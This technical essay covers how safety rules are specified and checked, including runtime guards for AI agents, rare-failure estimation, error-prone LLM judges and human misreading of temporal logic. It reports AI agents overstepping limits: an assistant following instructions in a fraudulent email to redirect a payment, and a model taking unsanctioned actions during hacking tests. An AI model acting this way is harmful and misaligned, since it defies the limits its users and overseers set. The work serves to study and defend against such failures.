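Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from its design, since it never passes on a call that breaks the rules. All three models also completed more tasks with it than without it, which is the more informative result. But Qwen3-32B took longer on ordinary tasks, averaging 480 seconds across both businesses with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules unaided.

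The guarantee covers only what is written in the formula. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The condition Kamath and colleagues print for this rule allows a refund to any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". On its own, it would also allow a refund to a gift card that isn't in the customer's account.

A record of approval can be wrong too. If the model writes the record itself, it may enter "I'll think about it" as a yes, and the payment will then satisfy the formula even though the user never approved it. A confirmation button that only the user can press would be more reliable.

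### Every permitted sequence of calls

Kamath and colleagues also come closest to the last rule in the first table. They prove that every run that ends normally under Agent-C complies with the specification, using an inductive invariant like the one for the speed limit. The empty record complies, and Agent-C adds a call only if the longer record still complies, so the record complies at every step.

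The proof holds whichever call the model proposes, so it doesn't require analysing the model's weights and applies to a model of any size. For the collision avoidance proofs, by contrast, analysts had to work out which advisories the networks could give.

A set of rules can permit every tool call in a sequence that causes harm. Suppose the assistant needs the user's confirmation to make a payment, but not to edit a payee's saved account details. The user confirms a payment to the electricity company. The assistant then follows instructions in a fraudulent email and changes the company's account number before making the payment. The payment has a matching confirmation, but the money goes to an account the user never approved.

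A program can search for sequences of calls that lead to an unapproved transfer, without running the model. It needs to track only whether the user has confirmed the payment and whether the account number has changed since then. That gives at most four combinations, so the program can try every permitted call from each one. It finds a bad sequence with three steps: confirm, edit, pay. If editing the account number cancels the confirmation, the same search shows that no sequence of these calls, however long, leads to an unapproved transfer.

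This result holds only if money can't move in any other way. An assistant that also has a web browser might log in to the bank's website and bypass the payment tool.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) met a similar problem when it tested how well AI agents can hack. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI also gave the agents live internet access to download tools, but did not explicitly tell them how they could and could not use it. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI considers the missing instruction a potential contributing cause.

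### Reversing a disputed payment in time

A guard that only blocks calls can't enforce the 24-hour rule, because an assistant breaks it by doing nothing. The runtime would need a timer that starts the reversal before the deadline if the assistant hasn't. The bank may also take longer than a day to return the money, so a fairer rule would require the assistant to submit the reversal request within 24 hours.

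*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) monitors deadlines with a countdown that works like the clock in the braking example. One countdown is enough for a braking car because a single stop satisfies every pending deadline. The assistant needs a countdown for each dispute, because reversing one payment does not settle a dispute about another. If two open disputes shared a countdown, it would stop at the first reversal, and the other dispute would then go unmonitored or get a fresh 24 hours, depending on how the trigger is defined.

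ProbGuard's main purpose is to predict violations. It reduces each state in a set of recorded runs to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another and uses these frequencies as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. During a new run, it computes the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

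The ProbGuard team tested this on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model:

| Intervention | Unsafe tasks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe behaviour because it blocked most of what the model did, including useful work. Warning the model preserved more of the useful work, but about a third of the unsafe tasks remained.

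ProbGuard was also tested on driving software that contains no language model. With a threshold of 0.7, it gave up to 38.7 seconds' warning of a violation, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive in the test. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its average warning times in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds.

Each Markov chain came from only 30 recorded runs. ProbGuard calculates that a statistical guarantee would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the system and the kind of guarantee. Even then, the probability could be wrong by 0.1. An error of that size may be acceptable when deciding when to warn a robot, but it is 100,000 times the leak rate the fourth rule permits.

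### Estimating rare outputs

With a perfect judge, the zero-failure formula from the aircraft example would require about 3 million tasks without a leak. Several groups have looked for ways to estimate rare failures of language models from fewer runs.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a much simpler event, a model choosing one particular token (a word or piece of a word) to follow random input text. Their models had one, two or four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs.

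Some of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the token more likely. Another method can estimate the token's probability without finding any such input. It records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,536 records give $65{,}536^2$, or about 4.3 billion, artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token. This works well if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may not be. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both approaches outperformed plain sampling.

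Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Another method, which recombines activations, tends to overestimate the probability. Their method breaks the rare event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. If one in ten of the samples that reach each stage pass it, an event at the end of six stages has a probability of one in a million.

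Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu found that recombination can do better under such a penalty because it errs on the high side. When both errors are penalized about equally, their own method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer one. Someone checking for leaks would probably prefer an estimate that errs high. But these experiments all concern single tokens in tiny models, which is very different from a private fact in an email.

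In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size models made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers are based. The same request can produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next, so each request has its own probability of a harmful answer. The researchers measured this probability for up to 1,000 requests and used the ten highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

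Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that is exceeded by only one task in $n$. The forecast assumes that $-\ln(-\ln Q(n))$ rises in a straight line with $\ln n$, so when $Q$ is written as a power of 10, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose that the assistant's riskiest task in 100 leaks data with probability $10^{-6}$ and its riskiest in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 1 in 460, for the riskiest task in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

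Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a large number of requests. With 1,000 test requests, those forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning, but with errors of that size, a forecast can confirm a bound only if it is far below the bound.

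They did not study what happens when the requests change. A fraudster who learns which emails confuse the assistant will send more of them, and a forecast based on last month's mail will then be too low.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The sentences and keywords that Jones and colleagues looked for are easy to detect exactly. But their keyword for chlorine gas was "bleach", so a search for it would also flag a warning never to mix bleach with vinegar. A program that looks for card numbers in outgoing mail would miss other private information, such as a message telling the landlord that the user is in hospital. A language model can take meaning into account, but it also makes mistakes.

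Let $r$ be the true rate of violations, $s$ the share of violations that the judge catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of clean runs that it reports as violations. The judge then reports violations at the rate

$$m = s\,r + f(1-r).$$

If the judge wrongly flags 2% of clean runs ($f$ = 2%), it will report about 200 violations in 10,000 clean runs, and this number typically varies by about 14 between tests. If one run in 1,000 leaks data and the judge catches every leak, the expected number of reports rises only to about 210, which is within that variation. At a true rate of one leak in a million runs, leaks would add only 0.01 reports on average to a test of 10,000 runs. The judge alone therefore can't confirm a bound far below 2%.

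If the error rates are known, the tester can solve for the true rate:

$$r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

But the tester also has to measure $f$. If people check 10,000 runs and find them all clean, they can use the judge's reports on those runs to estimate $f$ with a typical error of 0.14 percentage points, which is 1,400 times the permitted rate of one in a million. To reduce the error to one in a million, people would have to check nearly 20 billion clean runs.

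Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If four judges each had a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, all four would wrongly flag about one clean run in 6 million. But language models trained on similar text may well misread the same email. Requiring all four to agree before reporting a leak also lets more leaks through. If each judge independently caught 90% of leaks, all four would agree on only 66% of them.

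DynaGuard's results show that a judge can perform poorly in practice. With Qwen3-32B, it let through violations in 23% of the shop's ordinary tasks. The share of tasks completed within the rules fell from 25.5% to 9.6%, which suggests that it also blocked many legitimate calls. It let the agent look up orders before identifying the customer, although a program could have checked that rule exactly.

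Comparisons between models can also depend on the judge's false alarms. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Suppose Astra received 1,000 flags and Sol received 2,000. If 500 of each model's flags were false alarms, Astra would have misbehaved a third as often as Sol. If Sol had 1,000 false alarms and Astra had none, the two would have misbehaved equally often.

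People can remove most false alarms by reviewing the runs that the judge flags. In 3 million tasks, a 2% false-alarm rate produces 60,000 false alarms, which take 5,000 hours to review at five minutes each. This review doesn't find the leaks that the judge misses. If the judge catches 90% of leaks, the test needs 3.3 million tasks without a confirmed leak instead of 3 million. Calculating this figure requires knowing how well the judge catches the rare kinds of leak that matter.

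A developer can also replace part of the privacy rule with one that a program can check. For example, the developer might let the assistant write only to the address on the bill it is paying, using a fixed form with an account number and an amount. This would prevent the assistant from telling the landlord about the hospital, but also from explaining why the rent will be late.

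## Whether people can tell that a formula says what they meant

A checking program compares runs with a formula, so it cannot find a mistake in the formula itself. The shop's condition for gift-card refunds was too loose, and only a person who compared it with the written policy could see that.

Many researchers claim that temporal logic makes such comparisons easy because every symbol has a fixed meaning. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. Three of the papers cited research on human understanding to support them, and none reported a test on anyone except their own authors.

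### Judging rules for capture the flag

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 participants. Each case showed a grid with a blue team, in some cases a red team that never moved, and an STL specification that restricted blue's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players. Participants judged 30 cases each, from a pool of 60, and chose one of three answers:

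- every plan that satisfies the rule wins;
- some plan that satisfies the rule loses;
- no plan can satisfy the rule.

Participants earned five dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the highest score. Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20%. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%, but half of the rules in the pool were valid, so a participant who called every rule valid would have scored about 50%.

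Participants tended to call rules valid. They judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but were usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. When approving a safety rule, accepting a bad one is worse than rejecting a good one.

Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The 13 who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Greater familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28).

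The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only reason for their mistakes.

Siu told MIT News that formal specifications might be interpretable in some abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation". That claim goes further than the experiment supports, because most of the participants had no training in formal methods, and engineers who check formulas for a living can use tools that the participants did not have.

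### How much the result on complexity can support

Siu and colleagues measured a rule's complexity by its number of symbols and by the depth of its syntax tree, which shows how deeply its operators are nested. The rules had 17 to 49 symbols and a depth of 2 to 4. Neither measure significantly predicted accuracy.

This is weak evidence against the assumption that more complex specifications are harder to validate. All the rules were short compared with those most mobile robots need. Errors also rose slightly with both measures, and Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have hidden a real effect.

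The untrained majority could have hidden one too. Someone who cannot follow the rules at all will do as badly on a short one as on a long one. Suppose that complexity affects only the 13 participants who knew formal methods, and that their accuracy is 10 percentage points lower on the more complex half of the rules. Averaged over all 62 participants, the drop is

$$\frac{13}{62} \times 10 \approx 2.1$$

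percentage points. The experiment produced 1,860 answers. If we split them into two equal groups, chance alone typically makes the groups differ by about 2.3 points, so the experiment would probably have missed this effect.

The rules were also all temporal formulas, some short and some longer, so the experiment cannot show whether a deadline is harder to understand than a speed limit, or whether a probability bound is harder than either. In every case, participants had to judge whether all permitted plans win. This may be hard however simple the formula is, because it requires considering every run, as a proof does.

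### Drawing examples before answering

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, used longer rules, with 43 to 97 symbols and a depth of 3 to 5. In each of ten cases, 55 participants answered "valid" or "invalid" to whether a rule would always bring a robot to its goal within 30 steps without letting it come too close to a red player. The temporal operators appeared as English words.

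Two of the three groups had to draw runs that satisfied a rule before judging it, either three winning runs to call it valid or one losing run to call it invalid. For one of these groups, a monitor rejected any run that broke the rule. The figures below leave out eight participants who gave up.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no monitor | 66% | 36 minutes |
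| Drew runs, with monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the extra time brought no clear benefit. Complexity was again not a significant predictor, but an effect would have been even harder to detect in this study. With about 430 answers, chance alone typically produces a gap of 4 to 5 points between the simpler and the more complex half. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to accept bad rules did not clearly reappear.

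Without a monitor, 34% of the runs that participants drew broke the rule they were meant to satisfy. But drawing correct runs did not always lead to the correct answer. When a rule was invalid, participants who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than those who rejected it. They could follow the rule, but three winning runs do not show that every run satisfying the rule wins. Some of those who correctly rejected the rule had relied on a losing run that it did not permit.

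One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is falsification by hand, and it suits the question better than looking for ways to win. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could help by showing people varied runs that only just satisfy the rule, which it could find by looking for low robustness.

### Common misreadings of temporal operators

A wrong answer in these games can come from misreading the rule or from failing to think of a losing plan. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied misreading on its own, using LTL. Two of them had been the only people in the room to notice a mistake a roboticist made while introducing LTL to an audience that already knew some of it. They surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before.

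The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". Without its outer "always", the braking rule from earlier becomes

$$p \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,4]}\,(v < 0.1),$$

which covers only a pedestrian whom the car detects at the very start. If she appears a minute later, the car can drive on and still comply.

"Until" caused several mistakes. Many students confused it with the "unless" operator in the BMW's fallback rule, thinking that $x\,\mathcal{U}\,y$ holds even if $y$ never happens. Others thought that $x$ has to stop when $y$ begins. In the earlier example of the broken-down car, the formula allows the hazard lights to stay on once the car reaches the hard shoulder, though an English speaker may expect the car to switch them off there.

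Researchers also misread "eventually". The task was to write a formula for a red light that is on in exactly one state, and a typical wrong answer was

$$\Diamond\bigl(r \wedge X\,\Box\neg r\bigr).$$

Its writers seem to have assumed that "eventually" picks out the first red state. In fact it can pick any of them, so a light that comes on, goes off, comes on again and then goes off for good satisfies the formula. A correct version is

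$$\neg r\;\mathcal{U}\;\bigl(r \wedge X\,\Box\neg r\bigr),$$

which keeps the light off until its only red state. With "pay" in place of $r$, the wrong formula would let an assistant pay the same bill five times, provided that it eventually stopped.

The students got 23% to 24% of the answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and the researchers got 15% wrong. The error rates rose to 47% for students and 28% for researchers when they wrote formulas from English. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found that other groups also made more mistakes writing formulas than translating them. Some of these groups also worked with a version of LTL for runs that end. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

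| Group | Judging one run | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students after lectures on temporal logic (2024) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers, mostly from a symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students with a textbook but no lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows are not directly comparable. But within each row, judging whether one run satisfies a formula was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest. The capture-the-flag players, who had to judge all permitted runs at once, were wrong 55% of the time. They had less training and more answers to choose from, but the gap suggests that the task can affect people's accuracy at least as much as the formula does.

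People show some of the bias towards saying yes even when they judge single runs. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 survey and found that people recognised runs that broke a formula less reliably than runs that satisfied it.

### Formulas written by language models

Because people find formulas hard to write, one alternative is to have a language model extract them from ordinary documents. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing*, using 37 documents about the drone autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 and the self-driving car system Autoware. Two experts independently extracted temporal-logic formulas from the documents, then checked each other's work. They agreed on 603 formulas, which served as the reference.

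The team ran each model three times on every document and pooled the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 52% of the 603 specifications, GPT-4o 47% and Llama 3.1 405B 45%. Between 17% and 24% of the models' formulas were wrong. Long lists were especially difficult. No model extracted more than 15 of the 44 specifications in a document on how a drone returns to its launch point.

The models favoured simple limits of the form

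$$\Box(\text{value} \leq \text{threshold}),$$

such as a maximum distance, at the expense of more complex behaviour. They also split single requirements into pieces. One document says that a drone "will climb or descend at up to 2.5m/s". The output contained one formula for climbing and another for descending, although a single limit on vertical speed, $\Box(|v| \leq 2.5)$, would have been enough. Li and colleagues accept that the pair is technically correct, but think that such formulas crowd out more complicated ones.

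Some formulas had no basis in the document. One involved a setting that controls which way a drone faces while following another vehicle. A model used 0 for one direction and 1 for the other, but the document gave no such values.

Li and colleagues raised the average share of specifications found from 48% to 62% by dividing the work into two stages, and the best model reached 72%. The model first marks the sentences that contain requirements and then translates them one at a time, so a person can compare each formula with the sentence it came from. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

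Even at 72%, about 170 of the 603 requirements are missing. A missing formula is harder to spot than a wrong one because reviewers have nothing to read. If most of the missing requirements are about order and timing, a drone could pass every extracted check even though no one has tested whether it reacts in time.

A translator, human or machine, can also choose the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence. In "after the alarm, the drone climbs and turns within five seconds", the deadline may apply to both actions or only to the turn. A drone that turns immediately and climbs a minute later satisfies the second reading but not the first. The method in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) keeps several plausible readings of such a sentence and produces a candidate formula for each.

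### Choosing a formula by judging runs

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool that helps a user choose among candidate formulas by having them judge one run at a time, which is the task people do best. A language model proposes formulas for an English requirement, and PICK adds variants that contain common misreadings. It then takes two candidates and looks for runs that satisfy only one of them. The user says whether each run should be allowed, and the answers eliminate candidates until at most one is left.

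For the red light, the tool could show a run in which the light comes on twice. The wrong formula above allows this run and the correct one forbids it. A user who wants the light on exactly once rejects the run. This rules out the wrong formula without the user having to read either formula.

Prasad and colleagues tested the tool on people with almost no knowledge of LTL, using answers from the earlier surveys as candidate formulas. The median participant judged 8 runs when there were three candidates, 10 when there were seven and 13 when there were nine. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the same principle to sets that can contain millions of formulas. Each answer removes every formula inconsistent with it, so a few answers can rule out many formulas.

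Experts can benefit from examples too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a program that generates example signals for a formula so that the person who wrote it can see what it allows. The researchers, who had backgrounds in logic, used the program to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations.

These methods depend on the user judging each run correctly and on the right formula being among the candidates. If the right formula is missing, the user may reject every candidate, and PICK then reports that none fits. But a wrong formula can survive if each run that would expose it either satisfies all the candidates or breaks them all.

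## Whether more complex requirements are harder to validate

If complex requirements are harder to validate, tools should need more effort for them than for simpler ones on the same system. ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that uses the speed limit AT1, allows this comparison for falsification because research groups test requirements of very different forms on the same simulated systems.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of the competition, which had eight tools. Most tools make random choices, so each team runs its tool ten times on each requirement. A run succeeds if the tool finds a counterexample within 1,500 simulations. The organisers publish the falsification rate, which is the number of successful runs out of ten, and the mean number of simulations in the successful runs. They compare the number of simulations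 rather than the running time because the teams use different computers.

They also include random search, which picks inputs without learning from earlier results. If a share $p$ of all inputs breaks a rule, random search needs $1/p$ simulations on average to find one that does. A mean of 50 therefore suggests that about 2% of inputs break the rule.

The table shows results for the stricter of two input formats, in which each input stays constant for a fixed time and then jumps to a new value. The last column gives the lowest mean among the tools that succeeded in all ten runs.

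| Requirement | What must hold | Random search: successful runs | Random search: mean simulations | Best tool: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Car below 120 mph for 20 s | 0 | – | 1 |
| AT2 | Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 | 18.8 | 1 |
| AFC29 | Error in the fuel mixture below 0.007, normal mode | 10 | 25.1 | 1 |
| AFC33 | The same limit, power mode | 0 | – | 1 |
| SC | Steam pressure between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 s | 0 | – | None |
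| AT51 | After a shift into first gear, first gear for 2.5 s | 10 | 20.5 | 10.1 |
| AT52 | The same for second gear | 10 | 74.1 | 8.5 |
| AT53 | The same for third gear | 10 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| AT54 | The same for fourth gear | 10 | 47.9 | 23.3 |
| AT6a | If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, car below 35 mph for the first 4 s | 10 | 156.6 | 30.7 |
| AT6b | The same with 50 mph and 8 s | 10 | 472.2 | 53.3 |
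| AT6c | The same with 65 mph and 20 s | 10 | 326.8 | 34.6 |
| AT6abc | AT6a, AT6b and AT6c together | 10 | 149.0 | 42.8 |
| CC2 | Within every 30 s, the gap between two cars reaches 15 | 10 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| CC4 | Within every 30 s, the gap starts a 5 s stretch at 8 or more | 0 | – | None |

The means can mislead because they leave out unsuccessful runs. On SB3, a requirement not shown here, random search succeeded in one run out of ten, on the eighth simulation. Random search's published mean is therefore 8, although the ten runs used about 13,500 simulations in total. Peltomäki and Porres suggest using survival curves, a method from medicine, to show how many runs are still without a counterexample after each number of simulations.

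### Form is a poor guide to difficulty

About two thirds of random drives violate AT53, one of the gear-change rules with nested temporal operators, because the car shifts into third gear and leaves it too soon. AT1 is a plain speed limit, but no violation of it occurred in 15,000 simulations of random search.

Peltomäki and Porres found the same contrast in the 2023 benchmarks. They dropped every requirement that random search broke in more than half of 50 runs of at most 75 simulations each. This removed all four gear rules but not AT1. It also removed three plain limits: AT2, AFC29 and a limit on the gap between two cars. They dropped two more plain limits, SC and AFC33, because at most one competition tool had broken them. Plain limits were therefore among both the easiest and the hardest requirements to break.

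Of the 28 requirements in the stricter format in the 2026 results, 8 are state limits and 20 are temporal rules, which compare different moments of a run. Random search broke 3 of the 8 state limits and 12 of the 20 temporal rules in all ten runs. This doesn't establish that temporal rules are easier to break, since eight of the 12 concern a single model, the car with the automatic transmission. Rules with the same depth of nesting can also differ in difficulty. CC4 and CC5, two of the rules about chasing cars, both nest temporal operators three deep, yet random search never broke CC4 and broke CC5 in all ten runs.

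AFC29 and AFC33 provide a cleaner comparison because they use the same formula and differ only in the permitted throttle angles, which are below 61.2 degrees for AFC29 and between 61.2 and 81.2 degrees for AFC33. At the larger angles, the engine's controller stops correcting its output from measurements and relies on a calculation made in advance. Random search found inputs that broke the limit every time for AFC29 but never for AFC33.

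Changing only the numbers in a requirement can also affect how hard it is to break. Peltomäki and Porres tried two versions of AT6 with a 30-second window. One requires a car whose engine stays below 4,500 rpm to stay below 80 mph, and the other uses 2,700 rpm and 50 mph. Random search broke the version with the higher numbers sooner. AT6a and AT6b also have the same structure, but in the 2026 table AT6b took three times as many simulations as AT6a.

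Making a formula longer can make it easier to break. AT6abc joins three rules with "and", so a drive that breaks any one of them breaks the whole formula. On average, random search therefore needs no more simulations to break AT6abc than to break the easiest of its three rules. Joining rules with "or" has the opposite effect, because a counterexample must then break all of them.

Difficulty also depends on the shape of the inputs. In the competition's freer format, inputs may change smoothly instead of jumping. Random search found a violation of AT51 in only one of ten runs in this format, or once in about 14,400 simulations, compared with once in about 20 simulations in the stricter format. AT52 was easier to violate in the freer format, taking a mean of 4.1 simulations instead of 74.1. A difficulty score based only on the formula could not reflect these differences.

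### Which forms engineers write

The benchmarks also give a rough idea of which forms of requirement engineers use. The competition lists 29 formulas, including a rule that a fighter jet must not hit the ground. Nine are state limits, usually with a time window. The other 20 relate what happens at different moments, through deadlines, minimum durations or conditions such as the one in AT6. None of the 29 bounds a probability, and every "eventually" has a deadline.

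The organisers selected these requirements to compare search tools, so their proportions may differ from those in industry. Competition requirements need time bounds, for example, because a simulation has to end. In the study by Abid and colleagues, only 4 of the flight-information protocol's 22 requirements had deadlines. Aviation regulators set probability limits for whole classes of failure. How common a type is also depends on the stage of the work. An aircraft maker may need a probability limit for losing a flight control and many timing rules for the software that operates it.

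### A language model as the searcher

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the usual search algorithm with a language model, GPT-5 mini. After each simulation, the model receives the robustness and some outputs, then proposes the next input. The language model ranked first on 14 of 21 specifications, including two ties, against the best 2025 competition tool for each. They ranked tools by falsification rate, then by mean number of simulations. The language model had at most 100 simulations per run, while the competition tools had 1,500.

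The table shows the mean number of simulations in the freer input format. FReaK was the strongest 2025 tool on most of these specifications. It fits a simpler mathematical model to the observed runs and computes that model's reachable sets to find promising inputs.

| Requirement | Random search | Language model | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, speed limit | Never | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| AT51, first gear | 923 (1 run of 10) | Never | 8.7 |
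| AT53, third gear | 18.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| AT54, fourth gear | 932 (3 runs of 10) | Never | 2.4 |
| Magnet controller must settle | 38.6 | 97 (1 run of 10) | 2.0 |
| SC, steam pressure | Never | Never | 45.1 |

The order of difficulty changes from column to column. Random search failed on AT1 within the budget, while the language model succeeded on its first attempt. On the magnet controller, random search did far better than the language model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures on AT51 and AT54 to gears being whole numbers, which gives many different drives the same robustness, as in the braking example.

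These results count simulations and leave out time and money. On the car model, each step with GPT-5 mini took 82 seconds on average, so the method suits systems that are slow or expensive to simulate. The benchmarks are also public, so descriptions of them may have been in a language model's training data. This may matter little on AT1, because anyone who knows what a throttle does can guess that pressing it fully makes the car go faster.

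### What a search cannot show about proof

If a tool finds a violation of a requirement, the requirement is false for that system and cannot be proved. The competition therefore measures how hard it is to refute false requirements, not how hard it is to prove true ones.

A system may violate a requirement even if no tool finds a violation. None of the 2026 entrants found a violation of the condenser's steam-pressure limit, but FReaK, which did not take part that year, had found one in all ten of its runs in 2025.

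Statistical guarantees from a search also need careful interpretation. Part-X, a competition method, estimates what share of all inputs breaks a rule and gives a 95% confidence interval. For AT52 in the stricter format, both ends of the interval were zero, although Part-X had found a violation in every run. Random search suggests a share of about 1.3%. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these intervals in depth.

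Lengthening a requirement also has opposite effects on search and proof. To prove AT6abc, an analyst must prove all three of its parts, but a search has to find a violation of only one. When three rules are joined with "or", proving any one of them is enough, although the combination may hold even if none of the three holds on its own.

Exhaustive checks of several rules on the same model give better evidence about proof. In Merz's lift model, a requirement of eventual service took much longer to check than simple assertions, but in Abid and colleagues' railcar model, a deadline made almost no difference. Temporal requirements can therefore take longer to prove, but how much longer depends heavily on the model.

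### Two questions inside one ranking

Ranking requirements from state limits to temporal rules, probability bounds and reachable sets mixes two questions. The first is what a single run must do, such as stay below a speed, keep events in order or meet a deadline. The second is how many runs must do it. Any answer to the first question can be combined with any answer to the second.

| Demand on one run | Every run | All but a small fraction |
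|---|---|---|
| State limit | No drive exceeds 120 mph. | At most one drive in a million exceeds 120 mph. |
| Order | The car never leaves fallback mode before the driver takes over. | It does so on at most one drive in a million. |
| Deadline | The car always stops within 4 seconds of detecting a pedestrian. | It misses the deadline on at most one drive in a million. |

A temporal rule and a probability bound are therefore not successive steps on one scale. The deadline in the last row is the same in both columns, and the formula in either column could be much longer.

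A system can fail a requirement that covers every run but meet one that allows rare violations. The language model needed one simulation to show that some drives break AT1. But suppose the requirement is that at most one random drive in 1,000 breaks it. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 drives without a violation support this with 95% confidence, and random search in the same competition made 15,000 without one. This is weak evidence about real drivers, who press the throttle to the floor more often than random inputs do.

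Neither a requirement on every run nor a bound on the probability of failure is always harder to check. A requirement on every run is easy to refute, since one failing run is enough, but it is usually impossible to prove by testing. Confirming a failure bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. A single failure does not strictly refute the bound, but if the bound held, the chance of a failure in the first 1,000 random runs would be at most 0.1%. A failure found by a guided search is not by itself evidence of how often failures occur, because the search is designed to find them.

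Proving a stricter requirement also proves the weaker ones it implies. If no run can break a rule, the failure probability is zero under any distribution of the allowed disturbances, so nobody needs to estimate it. An engineer may therefore find it easier to prove the strict requirement than to estimate the failure probability for a weaker one.

Whether a requirement on a single run counts as temporal depends partly on what the engineer includes in the state. As with the braking deadline, adding a clock can turn a gear rule into a state limit. If the state includes the previous gear and a timer that restarts at each shift, AT51 forbids any state in which the car has just left first gear with less than 2.5 seconds on the timer. This enlarges the description of the state without changing the car's behaviour.

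### When a state limit is a reachability constraint

An invariant can be stated as "every run is always safe" or as "unsafe states are unreachable." The two statements are equivalent because each is false exactly when some possible run contains an unsafe state.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) defines a reachability specification by a set of allowed starting conditions, inputs and times, and a set of unsafe states that no allowed combination may lead to. AT1 can be written this way if the car starts at rest, every throttle and brake signal and every time up to 20 seconds is allowed, and any speed of 120 mph or more is unsafe. The simplest rule in the ranking is then a reachability requirement, although it still permits the same drives.

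Kundu and colleagues apply this equivalence by training a neural network to imitate a simulated system, then using tools made for finding unsafe outputs of neural networks. They replay each counterexample in the original simulation, because the network may have imitated it badly. The same method can be used to search for violations of a speed limit or a minimum distance between aircraft.

Reachability requirements seem harder to validate because people associate them with proof. A monitor can easily check the separation of two aircraft on one flight, but the proof for HorizontalCAS took days of processor time. Proving a speed limit for the same aircraft would also require covering every reachable state, although a simpler calculation might be enough.

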